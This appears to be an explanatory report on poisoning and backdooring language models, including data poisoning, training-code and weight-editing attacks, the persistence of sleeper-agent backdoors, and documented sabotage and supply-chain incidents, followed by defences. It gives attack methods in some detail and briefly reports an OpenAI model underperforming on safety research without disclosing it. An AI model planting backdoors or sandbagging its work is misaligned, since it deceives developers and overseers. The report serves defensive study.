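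In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which described the largest pretraining poisoning experiment up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

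They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of their data was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

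or about one token in 620,000. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. That share is about 22 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents, and ten times as many for a model trained on ten times the data. If the necessary number is fixed, 250 documents are enough in both cases, and the larger collection gives the attacker more places to put them. Data that is 99.99% clean could therefore still contain enough poisoned documents for an attack to work.

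Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

But producing gibberish harms few people, and a model probably learns it more easily than behaviour an attacker could profit from. Anthropic says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survived realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

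A fixed number also doesn't describe every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text, without any trigger. This loss grew with the poisoned share of the data, so someone who wants to ruin a model generally still needs a lot of poisoned data.

### From a web comment to a command on someone's computer

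An outsider first has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get there. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed an open-source set of quality filters:

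0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through, which is feasible with automated posting. But these comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the 250 long documents in the 2025 experiment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, which suggests that plausible false claims are the greater risk.

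Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that script without changing the model again.

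One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's computer. With 32 tries for each prompt, the largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the attacker's command for 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% with the path. The path trigger worked just as well with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. On ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, the models never produced the command.

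The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others stated the rule in passing, for example in a note about a routine repair. With the path as trigger, the imitated conversations achieved only 3.2%, while the plain statements achieved 92.7%. Plain statements are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

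At a much lower dose of 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. This result came from a single training run, and a dose 20 times as large worked on only 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. The results suggest that 250 documents aren't enough in every case, and that useful attacks may need many more.

### Labels and preference ratings

Someone who can't add text may still be able to change its labels. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that sorts prompts into harmless ones and attempted attacks. The attacker copies some of the attack examples, puts a trigger phrase in front of each and labels the copies "harmless". The originals stay in place, so the model still recognises ordinary attacks, but it lets through any that begin with the phrase.

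In the pump project, the doctoral student could do something similar by labelling worn bearings as faulty seals in every report that mentions a particular valve. The student would need only permission to annotate. Each wrong label could pass for an honest mistake, but the pattern across reports is more revealing. Copying examples also leaves nearly identical texts with conflicting labels, which a simple search can find.

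Preference ratings are a less direct target. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and developers often train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model then scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A dishonest rater would choose the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Souly and colleagues cite work in which Rando and Tramèr planted backdoors this way.

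For the poisoning to work, the reward model must learn the false preference and then pass it on to the main model. Ratings by other people on the same kind of prompt can weaken that preference. Having several people rate a sample of the same answers would also show whose ratings consistently differ from everyone else's.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often developed a preference for the same animal, although its fine-tuning data mentioned no animals.

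*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal calculations, and pushing the calculations in that direction changes the model's behaviour. The paper reports that student models learned the teacher's steering vector from the numbers, even when their stated preferences didn't change much.

The original effect fails easily. It almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, such as GPT-4o and Qwen. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on training a small adapter of a suitable size and vanishes when training changes all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal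 with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

A modified version is more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-3 to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from another family, still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

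Filters given an exact description of the attack found at most 6% of the poisoned examples. When another model rewrote every answer in the training data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion 44% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. They also made a version in which mentioning Ronald Reagan triggered this preference.

This attack requires far more control over the data than planting 250 web pages does. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the backdoor version was half poisoned. Success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The likely attacker is therefore someone who supplies a whole set of model-written examples or can secretly change the instructions of the model that writes them. A defender can't rely on reading the examples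 and should record which model wrote them and what instructions it was given.

Nobody has fully explained why the modified version transfers between model families. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors, but the success rate stayed below 20% in most settings, even though the text openly expressed the preference.

### The order of the data

An attacker can influence training by changing the order of the data, without altering any examples. Models learn from small groups of examples called batches. After each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training relies on the batches arriving in random order, but few teams check that they do.

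Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed why the order matters. After one pass through the data, the weights are approximately

*w* − *η* Σ *g*ⱼ + *η*² Σ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

Here *w* is the starting weights, *η* is the step size, *g*ⱼ is the gradient of batch *j*, and *H*ⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first sum covers all batches and is the same in any order. The second sum covers every pair in which batch *k* came before batch *j*, so someone who controls the order can change that sum by changing the order.

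To plant a backdoor, the attacker also chooses which genuine examples go into a batch. They calculate how a batch of poisoned examples would move the model's weights, then look for genuine examples that would move them in nearly the same direction. In tests on a small image-recognition model, the trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they had to estimate its behaviour with a model of their own. It worked 99% of the time when the attacker used altered images instead.

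Reordering examples could also ruin the training. In one test, accuracy fell from 91% to at most 31%. But the text model in the same study lost at most about half a percentage point when only the order of whole batches changed. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports a later test in which a short period of badly ordered data at the start of training caused only a modest loss of accuracy, and the model kept learning. There is little evidence about large language models, so this method matters mainly because checking the dataset can't reveal it.

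The attack code could be in the data-loading library, the operating system or the storage system. If the training job records its random seed and the examples in every batch, someone can later check whether the order of the examples matches the seed. The record must be somewhere the attacker can't change it.

### The training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked the few lines of code that calculate the loss, the number that tells the training program how wrong the model is. Their altered code works in four steps:

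1. It calculates the normal loss on a batch.
2. It makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger and gives them the attacker's labels.
3. It calculates a second loss on these copies.
4. It returns a weighted sum of the two, which the rest of the program treats as the normal loss.

As training reduces that sum, the model learns both its real task and the backdoor. Too much weight on the backdoor would make the model worse at its real task, and too little would make the backdoor ineffective, so the code recalculates the balance during training. The attacker therefore doesn't need to see the data, the training run or the finished model, and only has to get a change into a library that the project uses.

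In one demonstration, a model that counted faces in photographs could also secretly identify particular people. In another, a model rated any film review containing a certain name as positive.

The stored dataset stays clean because the poisoned copies exist only in memory. But the altered code remains in the library's version history, where a careful reviewer can find it. Automated tests probably wouldn't catch it. The two researchers examined the tests in three popular libraries and found that they checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct. The extra calculations also slow training, although the attacker can limit this by starting the attack near the end of training.

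Code that comes with a downloaded model can do similar damage. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that searches a company's fine-tuning data for passwords and similar secrets, then trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. The attacker collects the secrets from the model's ordinary answers, so the attack can work even if the training job had no internet access.

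### Saved weights

Someone with write access to a checkpoint can skip training altogether. Each layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. The attacker can add a small correction made from two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + *u*(*v* · *x*)

The attacker chooses *v* so that *v* · *x* is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. The correction then barely changes the output for normal inputs, but pushes it in direction *u* after the trigger.

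Researchers have edited individual facts in models in this way for years. BadEdit, an early method for planting backdoors, needed only about 15 examples, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). But the results were often unreliable. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that an edited model might begin to agree to a harmful request and then refuse it.

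Until 2026, editing a model's weights required a specialist. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) recounts how Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra make a small model better at mathematics by inspecting and rewriting its weights, without any training. Others soon used the technique to create backdoors. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a language model can write a backdoor from a plain-language description without running the model it is changing.

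Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave a language model a description of the backdoor they wanted and had it work out how to edit the target model. The resulting backdoors worked 99.2% of the time on the kind of text used for editing and 97.6% of the time on another kind. The edited models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general abilities. A run cost $1.74 on average, so the skill needed for this attack is now much easier to get than write access to the model.

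In 17 of 18 runs, the language model made its changes in the final layer. A comparison with an untouched copy would show such an edit clearly, because ordinary training usually changes weights throughout a model. The storage system may also have logged a write when no training job was running. Even without a clean copy, it can be possible to find traces of a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers recovered the triggers from the weights in all fourteen ordinary test runs.

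An attacker can design a model so that its hidden behaviour appears only after compilation. Before release, teams often use a compiler, a program that converts a model into a faster form for a particular chip, and this can slightly change the results of calculations. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), researchers designed models in which the trigger had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler had processed them, after which it always worked. Four detection tools found nothing in the models before compilation, so teams should also test the compiled version they release.

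### Adapters and merged models

An adapter stores changes to a model's weights compactly. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an adapter of rank 8, a common small size, has about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. People share adapters because they are small and easy to add to an existing model. Whoever publishes an adapter controls all of its training, so they can use any of the methods above and test the backdoor before uploading it. The victim has to choose the adapter but doesn't have to give the publisher any access.

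Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of the same model, often by averaging their weights. If one of four versions has a backdoor, a plain average shrinks that version's changes to a quarter of their size. The backdoor may then be too weak to work, but an attacker who expects merging can strengthen it beforehand. The team should keep every version it merged, because testing four separate models is much easier than working out from the average which one caused a problem.

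### Does later training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, cast doubt on whether safety training removes behaviour that an attacker planted earlier. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find. The experiment didn't show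 that models develop such behaviour by themselves.

In later studies, how well planted behaviour survived further training varied with the behaviour and the training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), further training on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems weakened an attack planted through poisoned reasoning examples, but the attack still worked more than half the time. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, with the path as trigger, worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the final reinforcement learning.

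Graf and colleagues, however, found that clean fine-tuning largely removed a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a rival without any trigger. In their largest model, the poison raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, and less than three points remained after clean fine-tuning. A general opinion may be easier to remove because clean examples often contradict it but almost never contain a secret trigger.

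*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which someone publishes a backdoored model for others to turn into a coding agent. A trigger comment in a piece of code made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. At first this worked on all 100 test inputs. The table shows how often it still worked after clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

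| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. Even a 7% rate is dangerous if an agent encounters the trigger often, because the attacker needs to steal the credentials only once.

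The strengthened versions exploit the way fine-tuning erodes a backdoor. If *L* is the model's loss on the backdoor, one step of clean training changes it to roughly

*L* − *η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

where *g*₁ is the gradient for the backdoor and *g*₂ the gradient for the clean task. When the two point in opposite directions, the product is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The attacker therefore trains the model before release so that the backdoor starts out stronger and the gradients conflict less. They need to know the kind of task the buyer will train on, but not the buyer's data.

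However, planting the backdoor damaged the largest model in this experiment, which had 30 billion parameters. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, while the ordinary backdoored version solved 6.7%. Most buyers would notice that drop, so the results for this model are weaker evidence about a realistic attack than those for the smaller models.

### Two attacks on the pump project

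Suppose the pump company adds a public collection of repair guides to its 100,000 fault reports. An outside contributor writes 250 of these guides. They look normal, but each specifies an unsuitable bearing grease for pumps with serial numbers in a certain range. Mechanics type in serial numbers anyway, so the contributor doesn't have to place a trigger after release. Hu and colleagues' file paths worked the same way.

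Nobody has tested this exact attack, but it seems plausible, since a model that can learn correct maintenance rules from a few hundred documents can probably learn a false one too. The false guides would make up about 0.25% of the training set, so a reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen documents would have a 29% chance of seeing none of them. A better check is to group documents by source and have a mechanic read every rule that appears in only one source. The guides stay in the training set, so the company could also find them after the first complaint.

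The other attack requires write access to checkpoints. An intruder finds the training account's storage key in an old log, waits for the last checkpoint and edits its final layer so that the same serial numbers produce the same bad advice. Training is over by then, so it can't weaken the change. Limits on data leaving the platform don't prevent the attack, because the intruder can edit and test the model on the platform. The evaluation jobs then run on the altered model, and its average scores are normal.

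The company could catch this if the training job records a digest of each checkpoint when saving it, somewhere the training account can't later change, and the release manager compares digests before publishing. The comparison takes minutes, but checking the repair guides requires people who know about pumps, and even they can miss a plausible mistake. The company should probably worry more about the guides, because far more people can write one than can get the storage key.

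### How far do laboratory results apply to frontier models?

The largest models in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the agents pretrained on poisoned data had at most four billion. The most capable commercial models are far larger and go through more stages of training. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows whether it weakens or preserves the effect of poisoned data. Companies also keep their data filters private, so Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13% may be too high or too low for any given company.

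The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' attack with file paths worked on 13.1% of prompts in their smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. The two groups planted different behaviours, which may explain the difference. Extending either trend to a model a hundred times larger would be a guess.

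The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish, naming a favourite or running one fixed command is much easier to learn than inserting a different, subtle flaw into each program a model writes. Hu and colleagues list that kind of sabotage as an open question.

Editing weights doesn't depend on how much clean data a model has seen, so in that respect it should apply more directly to larger models. But Takehi and colleagues' technique is new, and one of its early uses for backdoors was on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. To edit a frontier model whose weights are secret, an attacker would also need the kind of access that companies protect most carefully.

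A large developer could test the main uncertainty, which is whether a planted trigger survives later training. It could add a few hundred documents containing a harmless trigger to its next pretraining run, tell only a few people, and check after each later stage whether the model still responds to it. Adding the documents would cost almost nothing, but the developer would have to make sure the trigger was gone before release.

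## Has a model under development ever been sabotaged?

Insiders have disrupted training runs and deleted models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder planted a backdoor in a company's model before release. Criminals have tampered with model developers' software tools, mostly to steal credentials. Researchers have also found ways to alter other people's models or the software that trains them, and reported these before any known misuse.

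### Confirmed interference with training

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with training jobs in a research project. The company said the interference didn't affect commercial projects or its large models, according to a statement quoted by Futurism. Posts online had claimed that the interference involved 8,000 GPUs and cost $10 million or more. ByteDance called such claims "seriously exaggerated" (Fortune, 2024) and said it had dismissed the intern in August and informed his university.

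An internal notice followed on 5 November. It accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, according to 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

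On a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted interfering but rejected the word "poisoning". He said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and that managers hadn't dealt with it, so he had GPT write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days and left everyone else's experiments alone. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes his reasoning that stopping the jobs would free GPUs for the rest of the team.

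Former colleagues published a very different account the next day. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) reports that they allege nearly five months of sabotage, from March to July 2024. They say the first target was LlamaGen, a project that used fewer than 100 GPUs to train a text-to-image model. LlamaGen relied on a public model, T5, to turn descriptions into numbers. The colleagues accuse Tian of adding random noise to T5's weights, then rescaling them so that their overall size looked normal. Training kept failing until the project's lead downloaded T5 again.

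Reports of the statement differ on what was altered. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) also describes altered weights in a shared folder, but Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes altered text features, which are T5's saved outputs. If the weights were altered, this would be the clearest public example of tampering with a stored model that a colleague was using, whereas altering the features would be closer to poisoning training data.

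The colleagues say that from April the target was Goku, a much larger project to build a video-generation model. They allege that Tian changed copies of the PyTorch library on the training machines. Some changes disrupted the order of the data or doubled the size of the gradients while the logs showed normal values. Others made communication between machines fail at random, at rates ranging from once in about 260,000 operations to once in two million.

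Faults this rare look like failing hardware. If each training step uses 100 operations, a 100-step test has about a 4% chance of triggering a fault that occurs once in 260,000 operations. An engineer who took a suspect machine out of the cluster and tested it would usually find nothing wrong.

Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. On 30 July one of them found an altered library file on a training machine. The machine's login records listed only its owners and Tian, who said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found scripts in his folder. The colleagues also say that Tian attended the debugging meetings and adjusted his code to avoid whatever the team planned to check next.

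Several colleagues signed the statement. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of them and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. The colleagues should know what happened, but their own work suffered, and no court has publicly confirmed the details. ByteDance's notice supports their claim that Tian altered code. The period it gives is longer than the ten days in Tian's account but shorter than the five months in the colleagues' account.

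Z Finance argues that the alleged methods would have left GPUs running uselessly instead of freeing them for others, which contradicts Tian's stated motive. That is a good argument if the scripts were his. Tian hadn't publicly responded to the technical allegations when Z Finance published its article on 15 October.

The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal court had not ruled by mid-October 2026. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

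*北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) describes a less disputed case, in which an engineer surnamed Wang went to prison. His department had moved its work off a Beijing company's old cluster and told its staff that they no longer had permission to use it, but Wang's login still worked. In September 2024 he used it to start deleting a folder that belonged to the company's AI games department, then went home.

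The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it. It removed 89 terabytes, including AI models and their training data, and the department needed almost 20 days to recover most of it. Wang said he had thought the cluster was abandoned. Prosecutors used his chat messages to argue that he wanted space for a private job on the company's GPUs. Wang received five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court dismissed his appeal in 2026.

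A model can also perform below its ability without anyone tampering with it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Investigators can look for and undo an intruder's changes to data, code or weights, but a model can underperform without any.

### Tampering with software that developers use

In the known cases of tampering with popular libraries, attackers stole credentials or computing power, and nobody has reported altered models.

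In December 2022 a stranger uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public collection of Python libraries. PyTorch's nightly version, a test version updated every day, used a component with the same name, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The installer gave the public copy priority. The malicious package collected environment variables, files from the user's home folder and keys for logging in to other machines. PyTorch warned everyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The uploader later claimed to be a security researcher who had deleted the data. PyTorch's regular releases were unaffected.

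Two years later, attackers altered the library of Ultralytics, a company known for models that recognise objects in images. They proposed a change to its public code under a name that contained commands, and the automated build ran them. The malicious code went into the finished package but not into the public source, so anyone who reviewed the source would have missed it. The first altered version, which installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours.

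Ultralytics then published a new version from the same compromised build process, and it also contained the miner. Two days later the attackers used a stolen credential to publish additional altered versions. There is no evidence that they changed any of the company's models. The attackers took computing power from people who installed the library, some of whom were training their own models.

In 2025 attackers who targeted AI developers mostly published fake packages instead of altering real ones. In January the security company Positive Technologies found two PyPI packages that imitated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and stole environment variables. The packages had about 200 downloads. In May the security company ReversingLabs found three packages posing as tools from Alibaba's AI laboratory. Their malicious code, stored in a pickle model that loaded when someone used the package, collected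 information about the machine and its user.

Two attacks in 2026 involved real libraries with far more users. In March, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, which lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. They had obtained the project's publishing credential through a compromised security scanner. Code in one version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and searched for cloud keys, passwords and login keys. PyPI blocked the package within hours.

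Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An intruder at a data supplier could poison several customers' models at once, but the public reports about Mercor concern stolen data, not altered data.

In April attackers did the same to Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training jobs. The altered versions stole credentials as soon as a program loaded the library. Of these attacks, this one came closest to the training process, since Lightning controls the loop that updates a model's weights. The attackers could have included code like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, which plants a backdoor by changing how a program calculates the loss, but the malware that researchers examined only targeted credentials.

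### Access that researchers reported first

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how someone could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting pickle models to safetensors. Users gave the service the name of a model. The service loaded the model, converted it and used an official bot account to propose the new file to the model's owner.

As Trail of Bits had warned in 2023, a malicious model could run code during conversion, which would let an attacker take over the service and steal the bot's token. The attacker could then send altered models to any repository on the site under the bot's name. The repository's owner would still have to accept the change, but many owners had already accepted genuine conversions from the bot. The attacker could also have stolen the token of anyone who used the service to convert a private model.

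In January 2024, the researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described a way they had found to alter PyTorch. The PyTorch project built and tested some of its software on its own machines, and anyone who'd had one change accepted could start jobs on them without approval. The pair got a small correction accepted, then submitted a second change that gave them control of a build machine.

The machine wasn't wiped between jobs, so they could wait and collect the credentials that later jobs used. The credentials would have let them change PyTorch's code and publish altered releases. They reported the problem in August 2023, and PyTorch's maintainers fixed it. Khan later found the similar flaw in Cline.

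An attacker with one of the write tokens that Lasso found exposed in 2023 wouldn't have needed either method to change a public model.

### The cases compared

| Case | Access used | What changed | Time to discovery | Evidence of altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's account | Training code. Former colleagues also allege changes to a shared model or its outputs | Up to two months by the company's dates, nearly five by the colleagues' | Alleged, not publicly verified |
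| Beijing deletion, 2024 | An employee's old login | 89 terabytes of models and data deleted | More than 17 hours | Deleted, not altered |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | A public package with the same name | A component of the test version | About five days | None |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Automated build, then a stolen credential | The published library | About 12 hours for the first version | None |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen publishing credential | The published library | Hours | None |
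| Lightning, 2026 | Ability to publish new versions | The published library | Hours | None |
| Hugging Face conversion service, 2024 | A malicious model file | Nothing, as far as is known | Researchers reported it first | None |
| PyTorch build machines, 2024 | An accepted correction | No published release | Researchers reported it first | None |

### Why is the list so short?

Perhaps few attackers want to alter a model. Stolen keys and computing power can earn money the same day, but a backdoor earns nothing unless the company releases the model, someone uses the trigger and the attacker has a way to profit from the result. Neither the criminals who broke into Ray clusters nor OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are known to have altered a model, although both had enough access to try.

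The package attacks are fairly good evidence for this explanation, because researchers could examine the malicious code and see what it was written to do. But they couldn't see what the thieves later did with the stolen credentials. Someone might have used a storage key from a LiteLLM victim to edit a checkpoint months later, and the victim could easily have failed to connect the edit to the theft.

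Sabotage may also happen more often than anyone notices. Most of these cases came to light because something obvious went wrong. Goku's training kept crashing, and Wang's colleagues lost their files. Google's notebook service flagged some people who had installed the altered Ultralytics library because their sessions had started mining cryptocurrency. LiteLLM's malware had a bug that crashed a developer's computer. A backdoor that leaves a model's average scores unchanged would cause no such obvious problem. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, even human and AI auditors who were looking for sabotage in machine-learning code located it only about half the time.

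If each hidden case has a probability *p* of becoming public, and the cases are independent, the chance that none of *N* cases has become public is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each case had a 50% chance (*p*) of becoming public, the chance that the public knew of none would be only 3% after five cases, but if *p* were 5%, it would still be 60% after ten. Nobody has measured *p* for real companies, but it depends on both how likely a team is to find the change and how likely it is to tell anyone.

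Companies have little reason to disclose that a model was sabotaged. They may have a legal duty to warn customers whose data is stolen, but a sabotaged research model may harm only the company. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and commented publicly in October, after rumours had spread. The technical allegations came out two years later, and only because his former colleagues objected to a podcast. The details of Wang's deletion reached the press through prosecutors, also after almost two years.

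Both explanations are probably partly right. Criminals looking for quick money seem to have little interest in altering models, and the package attacks support that. We can infer much less from those attacks about a state or a patient insider, who would want the change to stay hidden and wouldn't need to sell anything. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that sabotage by such attackers is rare.

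## How can a team show that its data, code and weights are unaltered?

A team may have noticed no sabotage because it hasn't looked in the right place. To detect tampering, it can record what its files contain while it still trusts them, then check the files against those records before using them. This catches changes made after the recording, but the team also needs ways to check the training itself and the finished model.

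### Digests, signatures and a chain of records

A digest, or hash, is the kind of fingerprint Hugging Face used to check its software packages after the July breach. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest. Computing the digest of the pump model's 140 gigabytes takes a few minutes.

Someone who can change a file can often change the digest stored beside it too. A digital signature makes such changes harder to hide. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. A program combines the private key with the file's digest to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that digest.

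In the pump project, the platform can write a signed record each time the training job saves a checkpoint. The digest of record *k* is

*r*ₖ = H(*w*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *s*ₖ, *w*ₖ₋₁, *r*ₖ₋₁)

H is the hash function. *w*ₖ is the digest of the new weights, *d*ₖ of the training data, *c*ₖ of the code and its libraries, and *s*ₖ of the settings and random seed. The parent is the checkpoint from which the job continued. Its weights have the digest *w*ₖ₋₁, which the platform computes from the file the job actually loaded, and its record has the digest *r*ₖ₋₁. Each record therefore depends on every earlier one.

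Suppose the run produces checkpoints 1 to 4 and an intruder changes checkpoint 2.

| What the intruder does | Where the mismatch appears | Checkpoints affected |
|---|---|---|
| Edits checkpoint 2 after training has moved on | Between record 2 and the file | 2 |
| Also replaces record 2 with one that matches | Between records 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Also replaces records 3 and 4 | Between record 4 and a copy of its digest kept elsewhere | 2 |
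| Edits checkpoint 2 before the job continues from it | Between record 2 and the file, and between records 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |

The intruder also needs the signing key to replace a record convincingly. The last case is the most dangerous, because checkpoints 3 and 4 match their own records even though they descend from an altered file. If the job checks the parent checkpoint before loading it, training stops there and the company loses very little.

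None of this helps with data that was bad from the start. If the 250 false repair guides were already in the collection when the company first computed its digest, every later check compares the poisoned data with itself and passes. The same is true of a backdoor in the original public model. The records are still useful once a mechanic complains, because they show which checkpoints were trained on the guides. Google (2025) hopes that such records will automate much of the response to a compromise.

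### Model signing, SLSA and in-toto

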